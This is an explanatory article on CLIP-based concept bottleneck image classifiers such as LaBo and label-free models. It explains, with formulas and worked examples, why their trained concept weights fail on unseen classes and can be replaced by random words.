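# Concept-based image classifiers built on vision-language models, and why their learned concept weights often fail on unseen classes

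## Scoring an image against text, and what counts as an unseen class

A concept-based image classifier scores an image against a list of hundreds or thousands of short texts, called concepts, that name visual properties. Given a photograph of a bird, it produces one number for "hooked beak", another for "yellow belly", and so on, then predicts the species from those numbers alone. People build classifiers this way because, unlike with an ordinary neural network, anyone can look up which concepts counted towards an answer.

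Most recent concept-based classifiers use a vision-language model, a network that relates images to text and can therefore score an image against any concept written in words. A person who has never seen an okapi can pick one out from the description "striped legs, long neck, brown body", but many of these classifiers cannot recognise a class they had no training images of. Much of the trouble lies in the weights that tie concepts to classes.

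### How CLIP compares an image with a text

The usual vision-language model in this work is CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (Radford, Kim and colleagues, 2021) describes training two networks together on 400 million image-text pairs from the internet. The image encoder turns an image into a vector, and the text encoder turns a text into a vector of the same length. Within each batch of 32,768 pairs, training raised the cosine similarity between each image and its own text and lowered it for every mismatched combination. Cosine similarity is the cosine of the angle between two vectors, so it is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. Training therefore places images and texts in a shared space, where a photograph of a kestrel lies near the words for it.

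Classification then needs no further training. The user writes a text for each of $K$ classes, such as "a photo of a kestrel", and the text encoder turns the text for class $k$ into a vector $t_k$. For an image $x$ with image vector $v$, the probability of class $k$ is

$$p(k \mid x) = \frac{\exp(\cos(v, t_k)/\tau)}{\sum_{i=1}^{K} \exp(\cos(v, t_i)/\tau)}$$

where $\tau$, the temperature, is a number fixed during training that sets how sharply the probabilities favour the best match. The answer is simply the class whose text lies closest to the image. This is zero-shot classification. On ImageNet, a benchmark of 1,000 everyday classes, it gave Radford and colleagues 76.2% accuracy without any of the 1.28 million labelled training images.

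The formula has the form of a linear classifier, with the text vectors $t_k$ in place of trained weights. A linear probe has the same form but learns its class vectors from labelled images, so comparing the two shows how well a class name can replace labelled images. Radford and colleagues found that zero-shot CLIP did as well, on average, as a linear probe trained on four images per class. With full training sets, the probe usually did better by 10 to 25 points, which is a continuing reason to train something on top of CLIP. The gap can be larger on specialised material. *Generalizing Vision-Language Models to Novel Domains* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) lists satellite photographs and fine-grained categories among the images that such models handle badly without adaptation.

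### From concept scores to a class

Zero-shot classification scores an image against text without showing which features produced the score. If a photograph has a similarity of 0.27 to "a photo of a kestrel", we can't tell from that number how much the beak, the plumage, or the post the bird is sitting on contributed.

In *Concept Bottleneck Models*, Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020) split the classifier into two functions. The first, $g$, maps the image to concept values, and the second, $f$, maps those values to the answer. The prediction, $f(g(x))$, therefore depends on the image only through the concept values. For a dataset of 200 bird species, they used 112 concepts and made $f$ a single linear layer. Their best version misidentified 19.9% of the birds, compared with 17.5% for a standard network, but it let a user correct a concept value, such as whether the wing is brown, and see how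 the answer changed. The training images needed labels for their concepts as well as their species.

CLIP removes that price. A concept is a text, so the text encoder can turn concept $j$ into a vector $c_j$, and the concept score of an image is

$$s_j = \cos(v, c_j).$$

With $N$ concepts this gives a list of scores $s = (s_1, \dots, s_N)$. The second step multiplies the list by a matrix $W$ with one row per class and one column per concept:

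$$z = W s, \qquad z_k = \sum_{j=1}^{N} W_{kj}\, s_j.$$

The numbers $z_k$ are the class logits, raw totals that the same exponential formula turns into probabilities. The entry $W_{kj}$ is a concept weight, which sets how much concept $j$ counts for or against class $k$.

Row $k$ of $W$ therefore contains everything the second step has about class $k$. It is also used to explain predictions. For example, if an image scores 0.3 for "hooked beak", 0.2 for "spotted breast" and 0.1 for "webbed feet", and the kestrel row has weights 2, 1 and −1, the contributions are 0.6, 0.2 and −0.1. They add up to a logit of 0.7, and the explanation is that the image was classified as a kestrel chiefly because of the hooked beak. Without an image, the row describes how the classifier treats kestrels in general.

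Concept-based classifiers commonly learn each class's row of $W$ from labelled images, as LaBo and the label-free concept bottleneck models do for every class and concept. A few newer methods, including EZPC and MM-CBM, compute the row from the class name instead. Learning works only for classes that have images, so a trained classifier has no row for a newly added species. $W$ may also lack columns, because a new class can bring in concepts that were not on the list, as Zhang, Luo and colleagues (2025) point out in *Attribute-formed Class-specific Concept Space*.

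### The hand-made table

Before CLIP existed, Lampert, Nickisch and Harmeling (2009), in *Learning to detect unseen object classes by between-class attribute transfer*, set out to recognise animals without any training photographs of them, using descriptions written by people. They called the properties in these descriptions attributes. An attribute in their sense is something an animal has or lacks, such as stripes, and the CLIP literature would call it a concept. Some later papers use "attribute" only for a general heading such as colour or beak shape.

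The Animals with Attributes dataset joined 30,475 images of 50 kinds of animal to a table of 85 values for each kind. Each value records how strongly people associate a property with that animal. The dataset's download page at the Institute of Science and Technology Austria, *A dataset for Attribute Based Classification* (2009), credits the table to a 1991 article by Osherson and colleagues in *Cognitive Science*.

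The method had two stages. Forty of the animals supplied images for training one classifier per attribute: stripes or no stripes, and so on. For an image of one of the other ten, the attribute classifiers gave their probabilities and the table did the rest. Xian, Lampert and colleagues (2017), in *Zero-Shot Learning*, write the rule as

$$\hat{y} = \arg\max_{c} \prod_{m=1}^{M} \frac{p(a_m^c \mid x)}{p(a_m^c)}$$

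where $a_m^c$ is the table's entry for attribute $m$ and class $c$, the numerator is the probability that the image agrees with that entry, and the denominator corrects for how common the entry is among the training classes.

This is a concept bottleneck in other clothes. Let the entries be 1 or 0, and let $p_m$ be the probability that the image has attribute $m$. Then the logarithm of the numerator is $a_m^c \log\frac{p_m}{1-p_m} + \log(1-p_m)$. The last term is the same for every class and drops out of the comparison. What remains is

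$$\sum_{m} a_m^c \log\frac{p_m}{1-p_m} - b_c,$$

with $b_c$ a constant for the class. That is $Ws$ again, apart from the constant: the log-odds of the attributes are the scores, and the row of $W$ for a polar bear is the polar bear's line in the table.

The table did the job that trained weights later took over, and it worked even for an animal nobody had photographed. But filling in a table by hand doesn't scale. Fifty animals and 85 attributes require 4,250 entries. *Explaining CLIP Zero-shot Predictions Through Concepts* (Ozdemir, Christensen and colleagues, 2026) uses 4,751 concepts for ImageNet, so a table for all 1,000 classes would need about 4.75 million. Training fills in such a table automatically, but it needs images for each class.

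### Three ways to test

A class is seen if the concept classifier was trained on images of it, and unseen otherwise. Papers also call seen classes "base" and unseen classes "novel" or "new". How well a method does on unseen classes depends heavily on which classes the test allows as answers.

The easiest test offers only the unseen classes as possible answers. Xian and colleagues reran the 2009 method this way with newer image features, and its accuracy on ten unseen animals was 44.1%, compared with 10% for guessing. The generalised setting offers the seen classes as answers too. With the forty training animals added, accuracy on the same ten fell to 0.0%, while accuracy on the seen animals was 88.7%.

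A plain average of 88.7 and 0 is about 44, which sounds tolerable for a method that never recognises a new animal. Xian and colleagues therefore report the harmonic mean of seen accuracy $a$ and unseen accuracy $b$:

$$H = \frac{2ab}{a+b}.$$

If accuracy is 90% on seen classes and 30% on unseen ones, the harmonic mean is $H = 2 \cdot 90 \cdot 30 / 120 = 45$, while the ordinary mean is 60. If either accuracy is zero, $H$ is also zero.

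Some of the accuracy loss in the generalised setting comes simply from having more possible answers. Plain CLIP also loses accuracy, even though it has no classifier training to favour the seen classes, so a concept classifier's drop has to be compared with CLIP's. Ozdemir and colleagues tested a small CLIP model on a 100-class version of ImageNet. Its accuracy on the 20 unseen classes was 85.5% when only those classes were possible answers and 70.7% when all 100 were.

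The third test comes from work on prompts. Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2022), in *Conditional Prompt Learning for Vision-Language Models*, divided the classes of each of 11 datasets into equal halves, trained on 16 images per base class, and then scored the base and the novel half separately. They were examining CoOp, a method that replaces the words "a photo of a" with vectors learned from the training images, and their own CoCoOp, which also adjusts those vectors to each image. Average accuracies, in per cent:

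| Method | Base half | Novel half | H | Both halves competing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, hand-written prompts | 69.34 | 74.22 | 71.70 | 65.22 |
| CoOp | 82.69 | 63.22 | 71.66 | 65.55 |
| CoCoOp | 80.47 | 71.69 | 75.83 | 69.13 |

None of these methods is a concept classifier, but CoOp shows the pattern in its simplest form. Training raised its accuracy by 13 points on the base classes, which it trained on, and lowered it by 11 on the novel classes, so the harmonic mean of the two was about the same as CLIP's without that training. The two sets of classes are not equally hard, and CLIP itself scores higher on the novel ones, so it is fairer to measure the damage by comparing a method with CLIP on the same classes than by comparing the method's own base and novel scores.

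*Plug-and-play Class-aware Knowledge Injection for Prompt Learning with Visual-Language Model* (2026) still uses this format, reporting base accuracy, novel accuracy and their harmonic mean ($H$) with 16 images per class. The test is easier than the generalised one because base classes are never candidate labels for a novel image. $H$ in one setting is therefore a poor guide to $H$ in the other.

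### Unseen by the classifier, familiar to CLIP

"Unseen" describes the training of the concept classifier. It makes no promise about what the underlying network met before.

Researchers once treated overlap between the pretraining classes and the unseen classes as a flaw in the experiment. Xian and colleagues noticed that six of the ten supposedly unseen animals in the standard split, including the giant panda and the leopard, were also ImageNet classes, and that the network supplying the image features had been trained on ImageNet. They made a new split without the overlap. The 2009 method scored 57.1% on the old ten animals and 44.1% on the new ones. The new animals may have been harder in other ways, but every method they tried did better on the overlapping classes than on the rest.

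Hardly any test with CLIP would meet that standard. Radford and colleagues say they use "zero-shot" in a broader sense, for unseen datasets rather than unseen kinds of object. They gathered their 400 million image-text pairs with a list of 500,000 search queries that included every entry of WordNet, the lexical database from which ImageNet draws its classes. An "unseen" ImageNet class was therefore very probably a search term used to collect CLIP's training data. *No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data* (2024) finds that each fixed gain in accuracy on a concept requires multiplying the number of times it occurs in the pretraining data, and that accuracy is markedly lower for concepts that never occur. *Rethinking Few Shot CLIP Benchmarks* (2025) assumes that CLIP has already seen images like those in the standard benchmarks and proposes erasing that knowledge before testing, though it notes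 that erasure is hard to guarantee.

The overlap inflates absolute scores, but it also makes a concept classifier's failures harder to blame on unfamiliar images. If CLIP can identify an unseen class by name and a concept classifier using the same image vectors cannot, then the vectors contained the necessary information and the concept step lost it.

A second kind of exposure comes through the concept list. Language models often write these lists from the names of all the classes in a dataset, including the later "unseen" ones, as GPT-3 did for the lists that Ozdemir and colleagues use. The list therefore already contains concepts that suit the unseen classes, and only the weights are missing. A class added after the list was written would not have this advantage.

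A concept classifier offers an explanation as well as a prediction, and the explanation needs its own test. *Post-hoc Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) gives the usual argument for trusting the explanation, which is that all information passes through the concepts, so they should explain the prediction well. The concepts' contributions do add up to the logit, but a heavily weighted concept may not be a property of the class. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a classifier that recognises tigers by the jungle. The concept scores may also be wrong for the image, and Koh and colleagues warn that editing them in that case cannot be expected to do anything meaningful.

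Accuracy and explanation can also fail separately. A classifier may name an unseen bird correctly using weights that don't describe any bird. The reverse happened with the table of animals. People had written sensible descriptions of all ten new animals, yet the classifier built on them recognised none of those animals in the generalised setting.

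## LaBo and label-free models, which train a weight for every class and concept

The hand-made table of animals could describe a class without photographs because people had filled in every entry. LaBo, short for Language Guided Bottlenecks, gets its concepts from a language model and learns a weight for each class and concept. This training requires labelled images of every class. Yang, Panagopoulou and colleagues (2022) showed in *Language in a Bottle* that a classifier built this way could come close to a linear probe in accuracy, and later papers still use LaBo as a baseline.

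### How LaBo chooses its concepts

For each class, LaBo prompts the language model GPT-3 to describe the class's appearance, colour, pattern and shape. GPT-3 returns 500 sentences, such as "The hen is brown and has a white chest." A smaller language model splits these into short concepts, such as "brown" and "white chest". A text search then removes class names, because a concept like "a cake made of carrot" would reveal the class. Prompts for ambiguous class names need more detail. When asked about the "bishop of Llandaff", a dahlia, GPT-3 wrote about bishops until the prompt included the word "flower".

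LaBo keeps only some of these candidates, 50 per class by default. It prefers concepts that score high on images of a few classes and low on the rest. Let $\text{Sim}(y,c)$ be the average score of concept $c$ over the training images of class $y$. Dividing by the total over all classes gives shares that add up to 1, and the discriminability of the concept is the negative entropy of those shares:

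$$q(y \mid c) = \frac{\text{Sim}(y,c)}{\sum_{y'} \text{Sim}(y',c)}, \qquad D(c) = \sum_{y} q(y \mid c)\, \log q(y \mid c).$$

$D(c)$ is lowest when all classes score equally and rises as the score concentrates on a few of them. Choosing by $D$ alone could produce fifty wordings of the same feature, so LaBo adds a term for variety. If $S_y$ is the set of candidates for class $y$ and $C_y$ the set it keeps, LaBo looks for the $C_y$ that maximises

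$$F(C_y) = \alpha \sum_{c \in C_y} D(c) + \beta \sum_{c_1 \in S_y} \max_{c_2 \in C_y} \cos(c_1, c_2),$$

where the cosine compares the text vectors of two concepts, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ set the balance. The second sum is large when every candidate, kept or not, has a close relative among the kept ones. LaBo builds the set greedily, adding one concept at a time.

With one training image per class, this selection gave an average accuracy of 63.0% over 11 datasets, against 59.2% for concepts drawn at random from the candidates. With the full training sets, the difference was smaller, with accuracies of 85.7% and 85.1%. The selection needs labelled images because $\text{Sim}(y,c)$ is an average over photographs of the class. For a class without photographs, the method therefore fails at this step, before it trains any weights.

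### Training the matrix

LaBo next pools the concepts of all classes into one list. Each class gets a weight for every concept in the pool, including those GPT-3 wrote for other classes. For ImageNet, 1,000 classes with 50 concepts each make 50,000 columns, so the weight matrix has 50 million entries.

The concept scores come straight from CLIP and need no training. What LaBo trains is a number $U_{kj}$ for each class $k$ and concept $j$, which a softmax turns into the concept weight:

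$$W_{kj} = \frac{\exp(U_{kj})}{\sum_{j'} \exp(U_{kj'})}, \qquad z_k = \sum_j W_{kj}\, s_j.$$

In LaBo, the weights of each class add up to 1, so a class's logit is a weighted average of the concept scores. Yang and colleagues describe the normalisation this way in their text, but their printed formula sums over classes instead. In that version, each concept's weights add up to 1 across the classes, so adding a class would change the weights of all the others. Both versions make every weight positive, so a concept can count against a class only by having a larger weight for other classes. Normalising helped a good deal. Without it, average accuracy fell to 52.7% with one image per class and to 81.3% with full training sets.

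Before training, $U_{kj}$ is set higher if GPT-3 wrote concept $j$ for class $k$ than if it wrote the concept for another class. The initial matrix is therefore a rough version of the animal table, based on GPT-3's output. Training then adjusts the entries to reduce errors on the labelled images.

Much of the matrix's meaning seems to come from those starting values. Yang and colleagues took the five highest-weighted concepts for each of 20 classes per dataset, showed annotators ten images of the class, and asked which images each concept described. On average, the concepts fitted 24.0% of the images, compared with 14.1% when training began from random values. Both figures are low, partly because some datasets have very small, blurry images, but the difference suggests that training on labels alone doesn't give good descriptions the highest weights.

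LaBo's accuracy was strongest when images were scarce. Averaged over the 11 datasets, with a large CLIP model:

| Training images per class | LaBo | Linear probe |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 63.4% | 51.7% |
| 16 | 79.1% | 81.5% |
| All | 85.7% | 87.4% |

The quality of the concept text matters less as the number of training images grows. With one image per class, concepts from the largest GPT-3 gave 51.1% accuracy on ImageNet, and concepts from a version about 65 times smaller gave 43.1%. With all the training images, both gave 84.0%. Other researchers later replaced the concepts with random words and still got high accuracy.

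### Post-hoc and label-free models

LaBo works only with CLIP. Two methods from the same period can turn other kinds of existing image networks into concept classifiers.

Yuksekgonul, Wang and Zou (2022), in *Post-hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*, find a direction for each concept in the network's vector space. For "stripes", they collect 50 images with stripes and 50 without, train a linear classifier to separate them, and take the vector perpendicular to the boundary. If the network is CLIP, they can use its text vector for "stripes" instead. A sparse linear layer, in which most weights are zero, then maps the concept scores to classes. On CIFAR-100, a dataset of small images in 100 classes, accuracy was 52.0% with 170 concepts learned from labelled images and 60.0% with CLIP text concepts, compared with 70.1% for a linear probe on the same network.

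To close that gap, Yuksekgonul and colleagues add a second linear layer that maps the image vector directly to the classes and compensates for what the concepts miss. This hybrid reached 69.1%, but part of each prediction bypasses the concepts and has no explanation. The second layer also has one trained row per class, so a new class would have no row in either layer.

The label-free concept bottleneck model, which Oikarinen, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *Label-Free Concept Bottleneck Models*, introduced, needs no images with concept labels. GPT-3 proposes the concepts, and CLIP scores every training image against each of them. A linear concept layer on the chosen network then learns to reproduce the pattern of those scores. For one concept, let $P$ be the list of CLIP's scores over the training images and $q$ the list of the concept layer's outputs. Training maximises

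$$\text{sim} = \cos\left(\bar{q}^{\,3}, \bar{P}^{\,3}\right),$$

where the bar rescales a list to mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the cube applies to each number separately. Cubing gives most influence to the images on which the concept stands out. Oikarinen and colleagues discard any concept whose similarity stays below 0.45 on held-out images.

Label-free models then train their final layer on class labels, with a penalty on the absolute size of the weights that pushes most of them to exactly zero. Each class keeps 25 to 35 nonzero weights. The ImageNet model has about 4.5 million weights, of which 34,550 are not zero. Unlike LaBo's, these weights can be negative, and the explanations show a missing concept as "NOT" that concept. The model classifies one photograph as a red-headed woodpecker mainly because of its "red head" and partly because it lacks "a rosy breast".

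The label-free model reached 72.0% accuracy on ImageNet, compared with 76.1% for the network it was built on. On CUB, a standard test of fine distinctions among 200 bird species, the figures were 74.3% and 76.7%. However, Schmalwasser, Blunk and colleagues (2026) argue in *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models* that accuracy is weak evidence that the concept scores measure the concepts they are named after. If CLIP always gives "sky" and "clouds" high scores together, a layer trained on its scores will learn to do the same. A direction learned from one collection of images can also fail on another in which the concept looks different. *Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) adds that a purely linear concept layer may just transform the image vector without representing the concepts.

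### What has overtaken them

All these accuracies are now history. Srivastava, Yan and Weng (2024), in *VLG-CBM*, compared the methods after limiting each to an average of five non-zero weights per class, few enough for a person to read. Their own model, VLG-CBM, uses an object detector to find each concept in the training images, and drops any concept that the detector never finds. With the same small CLIP network underneath:

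| Model | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet | CUB |
|---|---|---|---|
| LaBo | 44.8% | 24.3% | 42.0% |
| Label-free model | 56.5% | 52.9% | 31.4% |
| VLG-CBM | 65.7% | 59.7% | 60.4% |

The comparison puts LaBo at a disadvantage because it was not designed to be sparse, and Srivastava and colleagues had to fit a new final layer to its concept scores. Even so, VLG-CBM was also the strongest earlier model in the tests of *Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026), where the new MM-CBM performed about as well. *AnyBottle* (2026) gets close to the accuracy of an unrestricted classifier with far fewer concepts, by adding at each round the concept that best explains the current errors. In *Caption Bottleneck Models* (2026), Cagliyan, Ozdemir and colleagues replace the concept list with captions written by a model that can describe images. A text classifier then predicts the class from the captions alone.

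VLG-CBM and the caption model are more accurate on the training classes, but both still need labelled training images to learn a row of output weights for each class.

### A zebra with no row

A small example shows what goes wrong with a new class. Suppose a classifier has three concepts and two seen classes, and training has produced these weights:

| | Striped | Hoofed | Orange |
|---|---|---|---|
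| Tiger | 2 | −1 | 2 |
| Horse | −1 | 2 | 0 |

Now someone shows it a zebra. CLIP does its part well and scores the image 0.9 for "striped", 0.8 for "hoofed" and 0.1 for "orange". The logits are

$$z_{\text{tiger}} = 2(0.9) - 1(0.8) + 2(0.1) = 1.2, \qquad z_{\text{horse}} = -1(0.9) + 2(0.8) + 0(0.1) = 0.7.$$

The classifier predicts "tiger". The three scores fit a zebra well, but the matrix has no zebra row, so the classifier can't predict "zebra".

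Reserving an empty row before training would not help. For an ordinary linear layer trained with the usual cross-entropy loss $L$, the slope of the loss with respect to one weight is

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial W_{kj}} = \sum_{x} \big(p_k(x) - y_k(x)\big)\, s_j(x),$$

where the sum runs over the training images, $p_k(x)$ is the probability the classifier gives to class $k$, and $y_k(x)$ is 1 if the image belongs to that class and 0 otherwise. Training moves the weight in the opposite direction to this slope. With no zebra images, $y_k(x)$ is always 0 for the zebra row. As long as the scores are positive, every training image then pushes every weight in that row down, "striped" and "hoofed" included. The classifier learns never to answer "zebra".

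### Concepts that the list lacks

The three concepts happen to suit the zebra. But an elephant and a rhinoceros would get nearly the same scores on "striped", "hoofed" and "orange", so no choice of weights could distinguish them. The matrix would need a new column, perhaps for "long trunk".

LaBo can compute a score for "long trunk" immediately, since CLIP accepts any text, but every seen class then needs a weight for it too. The label-free model has to retrain both its concept layer and its final layer. One of its filters also deletes concepts that CLIP doesn't score highly on any training images, so if no seen animal has a trunk, "long trunk" will probably be deleted even if GPT-3 proposed it.

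Concept lists also differ greatly between datasets. Zang, Yun and colleagues (2024), in *Pre-trained Vision-Language Models Learn Discoverable Visual Concepts*, adjusted CLIP to the concepts of one group of classes and then tested it on another. With LaBo's concepts, this adjustment raised accuracy by 0.2 points on other classes of the same dataset but lowered it by 1.5 points when they moved from ImageNet to CUB's birds. They attributed the poor transfer to LaBo choosing completely different concepts for each dataset. They trained a new concept classifier on images of the "unseen" classes, so the test measured whether the concepts transfer and didn't use the old weights.

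### Weights that depend on the other classes

The −1 for "striped" in the horse row comes from training against tigers. Early in training, the classifier gives tiger images some probability of being horses. Those images score high on "striped", so by the slope formula they push the horse's weight for that concept down. If the other class had been cows, hardly any image would have scored high on "striped", and the horse's weight would have stayed close to its starting value. Similarly, the lack of a "rosy breast" helps identify the woodpecker only because some other bird in the dataset has one.

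Training doesn't even determine the sign of such a weight. If we add 1 to the "striped" weight of both classes, the tiger's row becomes (3, −1, 2) and the horse's becomes (0, 2, 0). Each image's two logits rise by the same amount, its "striped" score, so the probabilities of tiger and horse don't change. But the horse's "striped" weight is now 0 instead of −1, so stripes no longer count against horses. A penalty on large weights usually determines which version training produces, but only based on the size of the weights, and either version would explain the same predictions.

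This freedom doesn't affect how the model chooses between tigers and horses, because that depends only on the differences between their rows of weights. But a row added for an unseen class has to be consistent with the particular weights that training produced.

### Writing the row by hand

Anyone can write a sensible row for the zebra: stripes and hooves count for it, orange counts against it. With weights (1, 1, −1), the zebra image gets

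$$z_{\text{zebra}} = 0.9 + 0.8 - 0.1 = 1.6,$$

which beats the tiger's 1.2. The problem seems solved, but the success is an accident of scale. In the shifted version of the matrix, which treats tigers and horses exactly as before, the same image gives 2.1 for tiger and 1.6 for horse. The hand-written row still gives 1.6, and the answer is "tiger" again. Doubling the two trained rows in the original matrix has a similar effect: tiger rises to 2.4, and zebra loses.

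A description of a zebra doesn't determine whether its weights should be 1, 2 or 10. Training sets the weights for the seen classes by fitting their rows of weights relative to one another, and a new class's row was not part of that fit. GPT-3 could supply the new row, as it does for LaBo's initial weights, but training has since moved the other rows away from their starting values. In the label-free model, the concept scores also depend on the training images, because each concept is measured in standard deviations from its average over those images.

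Oikarinen and colleagues edited weights by hand for classes that did have images. When their ImageNet model mistook a grasshopper for a cricket, they raised the weight of "a green color" for grasshoppers and lowered it by the same amount for crickets. Five such edits corrected 38 predictions on the validation images and made 17 others wrong. They advise checking every edit against validation data, because its effect on other predictions is hard to foresee. For a new row of zebra weights, images of tigers and horses could be used to measure how often the model mislabels them as zebras, but measuring how often it recognises zebras requires zebra photographs.

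### Spurious cues from the pooled list

When all classes share one pooled list of concepts, training can give any concept a high weight for any class if that reduces errors on the training images. One of the three highest-weighted concepts that Yang and colleagues show for the class "horse" is "large bed in the back for carrying cargo", which GPT-3 presumably wrote for trucks, another class in the same dataset.

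Zhang and colleagues looked at the concepts LaBo weighted most heavily for a few randomly chosen classes. They were comparing LaBo with their own method, ALBM, which allows each class only its own descriptions. LaBo's top concept for the black-footed albatross was "lays 4-5 eggs per clutch". A photograph of an adult bird can't show this, and it is false, since albatrosses lay a single egg. The top concept for the carnation was "national flower of Spain and Monaco", and for the Boeing 727-200 it was "delivered to federal express in 1986".

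CLIP scores these texts just as it scores "yellow belly", and a text about eggs may well score high on pictures of birds. If a text helps separate the training classes, it can get a high weight whatever its words mean. Restricting each class to its own concepts would prevent the horse class from using the truck bed concept, but a language model can also write a fact about the right class that images don't show, as it seems to have done for the carnation.

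Estimates of how common such concepts are vary widely. Yang and colleagues' annotators marked 4.8% of LaBo's top concepts as non-visual, a further 8.0% as nonsensical and 10.2% as containing words they didn't know. Zang and colleagues' raters judged only 66.8% of LaBo's concepts to be visual. The true share is uncertain because the two teams sampled the concepts differently and Zang and colleagues were proposing a rival method, but neither result suggests that the problem is rare.

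Visible cues can also mislead. The label-free model gets concepts by prompting GPT-3 for "the things most commonly seen around" each class, which can produce background concepts, such as jungle for the tiger. Such a concept raises accuracy on test photographs from the same source as the training set, but it also raises the tiger's score whenever an animal from an unseen class stands among trees. A well-written row of weights for the new animal wouldn't lower the tiger's score, which depends only on the tiger's own row.

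Checking each class's largest weights and removing the bad concepts is not enough either. On CUB, Srivastava and colleagues kept only the five largest weights of each class and set the rest to zero, which changed 81.4% of LaBo's predictions and 49.2% of the label-free model's. Most of LaBo's predictions therefore depend on weights too small to appear in a short explanation. A new class with a handful of sensible hand-written weights would have to outscore classes that use thousands of weights.

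## The random-word test of what trained concept weights encode

LaBo's high weight for "lays 4-5 eggs per clutch" could be a stray error in an otherwise sensible matrix, or a sign that a concept's meaning has little influence on its weight. One way to find out is to replace the concepts with meaningless text, retrain and measure how far accuracy falls.

### Random words in place of concepts

Yan, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Concise and Descriptive Attributes for Visual Recognition*, ran this test on eight datasets, using a CLIP model whose image vectors have 512 numbers. GPT-3 wrote the real concepts. For the random ones, they put together one to five words picked blindly from the whole English vocabulary. In both cases they trained a linear layer on CLIP's scores. Accuracies in per cent, for lists of 4 and 512 texts:

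| Dataset | 4 random | 4 from GPT-3 | 512 random | 512 from GPT-3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUB (birds) | 2.42 | 12.98 | 64.79 | 67.64 |
| CIFAR-10 | 31.26 | 60.30 | 92.81 | 93.67 |
| CIFAR-100 | 10.17 | 16.13 | 77.40 | 77.55 |
| Stanford Cars | 5.06 | 13.41 | 75.09 | 75.13 |
| ImageNet animals | 3.78 | 8.81 | 75.12 | 75.75 |

With 512 texts, meaningful concepts outperformed random words by less than three points on birds and by almost nothing on cars. Results were similar on the other three datasets, where the long lists were the same size as GPT-3's full pool. On food photographs, the random words did slightly better.

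On CUB, cutting the random-word list from 512 texts to 256 reduced accuracy only slightly, but accuracy dropped sharply at 64. Yan and colleagues also tried a list of near-duplicates, made by putting random colours in front of "wings". These gave lower accuracy than random words when the list was long and higher accuracy when it was short.

So meaning does matter in a small bottleneck, and the paper's method, LM4CV, builds on this. It uses the class labels to learn a small set of free vectors, keeps them close to the region where CLIP's text vectors lie, then replaces each with the nearest concept in GPT-3's pool. With 32 concepts for all 200 birds, it reached 60.27% accuracy, compared with 40.58% for 32 concepts sampled from the same pool. Some of GPT-3's advantage in the four-text column probably also comes from this kind of selection, since eight concepts sampled from the pool gave only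 7.02% on CUB.

### Why the words can be replaced

Put the $N$ concept vectors into a matrix $C$, one per row. If all vectors have length 1, the concept scores of an image with vector $v$ are $s = Cv$, and the logits are

$$z = Ws = (WC)\,v.$$

A linear probe computes $z = Uv$ from the same image vector, with one row of $U$ per class. The two classifiers are identical if $WC = U$. When the concept vectors span the whole $d$-dimensional image space, which takes at least $d$ of them, this equation always has a solution:

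$$W = U\,(C^\top C)^{-1} C^\top.$$

Multiplying by $C$ on the right gives back $U$. The formula works for any texts whose vectors span the space, whatever the words mean. Yan and colleagues suggest that random words do well because their CLIP vectors are nearly orthogonal. Spanning the space is enough in principle, but if the vectors almost coincide, as those for "red wings" and "yellow wings" presumably do, reproducing $U$ requires very large, precisely balanced weights that training is unlikely to find.

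Srivastava and colleagues proved what happens when the list is too short to span the space. They drew the concept vectors at random from a normal distribution and asked how closely a linear layer on $N$ such scores can imitate one row $u$ of a probe. The expected squared error in the logit is at most

$$E(N) \le \lambda_{\max}\left(1 - \frac{N}{d}\right)\lVert u \rVert^2 \quad \text{for } N < d, \qquad E(N) = 0 \quad \text{for } N \ge d,$$

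where $\lambda_{\max}$ is the largest variance of the image vectors in any direction. The reason is geometric. On average, $N$ random vectors capture a share $N/d$ of the squared length of $u$, and the part they miss matters only as far as images vary along it. For $d = 512$, a list of 256 halves the bound and a list of 64 lowers it by only an eighth. That fits the results on CUB, although the theorem limits the error in the logits and doesn't directly predict accuracy.

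Label-free models have the same weakness because their concept layer is also linear. *Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models* trained them on 100 ImageNet classes, once with random strings like "yeoxs" as the concepts and once with terms from Roman law. Both versions reached over 85% accuracy.

### One classifier, several explanations

If there are more concepts than dimensions, the equation $WC = U$ has infinitely many solutions. A two-dimensional image space with three concepts is enough to show what this does to explanations. Let the concept vectors be

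$$c_{\text{beak}} = (1, 0), \qquad c_{\text{breast}} = (0, 1), \qquad c_{\text{tail}} = (0.6, 0.8),$$

for "hooked beak", "spotted breast" and "long tail". The third vector is 0.6 times the first plus 0.8 times the second, so on every image the tail score is 0.6 times the beak score plus 0.8 times the breast score. Here are three possible rows for the kestrel:

| Row | Hooked beak | Spotted breast | Long tail |
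|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| B | 1.2 | 1.6 | 0 |
| C | 1.8 | 2.4 | −1 |

An image with vector (0.8, 0.6) has scores of 0.8, 0.6 and 0.96, and all three rows give it a kestrel logit of 1.92. The rows also give the same logit as each other for every other image, so no accuracy test can distinguish them. But row A puts all its weight on the long tail, row B gives the tail zero weight, and row C gives it a negative weight.

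LaBo's ImageNet matrix has 50,000 columns, and the large CLIP model represents each image as a vector of 768 numbers. Without further restrictions, each class's weights could therefore vary in 49,232 independent directions without changing any logit.

Restrictions on the weights narrow the choice, but only according to the size of the numbers, as with the tiger and horse weights. A penalty on the weights' absolute size, as in the label-free model, selects row A, whose absolute weights add up to 2, compared with 2.8 for B and 5.2 for C. A penalty on the squares of the weights selects a fourth set, (0.6, 0.8, 1), which also gives 1.92 and spreads the credit over all the concepts.

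LaBo normalises its weights differently, making them positive with a sum of 1. This rules out row C and makes each class vector in $WC$ a weighted average of the concept vectors. It restricts the confidence of the predictions more than it restricts which class is predicted. Shrinking all rows of a probe by the same factor and then adding the same vector to each doesn't change which class scores highest. If the list has more than $d$ concepts and their vectors don't all lie in one hyperplane, the rows of any probe can be shrunk and shifted in this way until each is a weighted average of the concept vectors.

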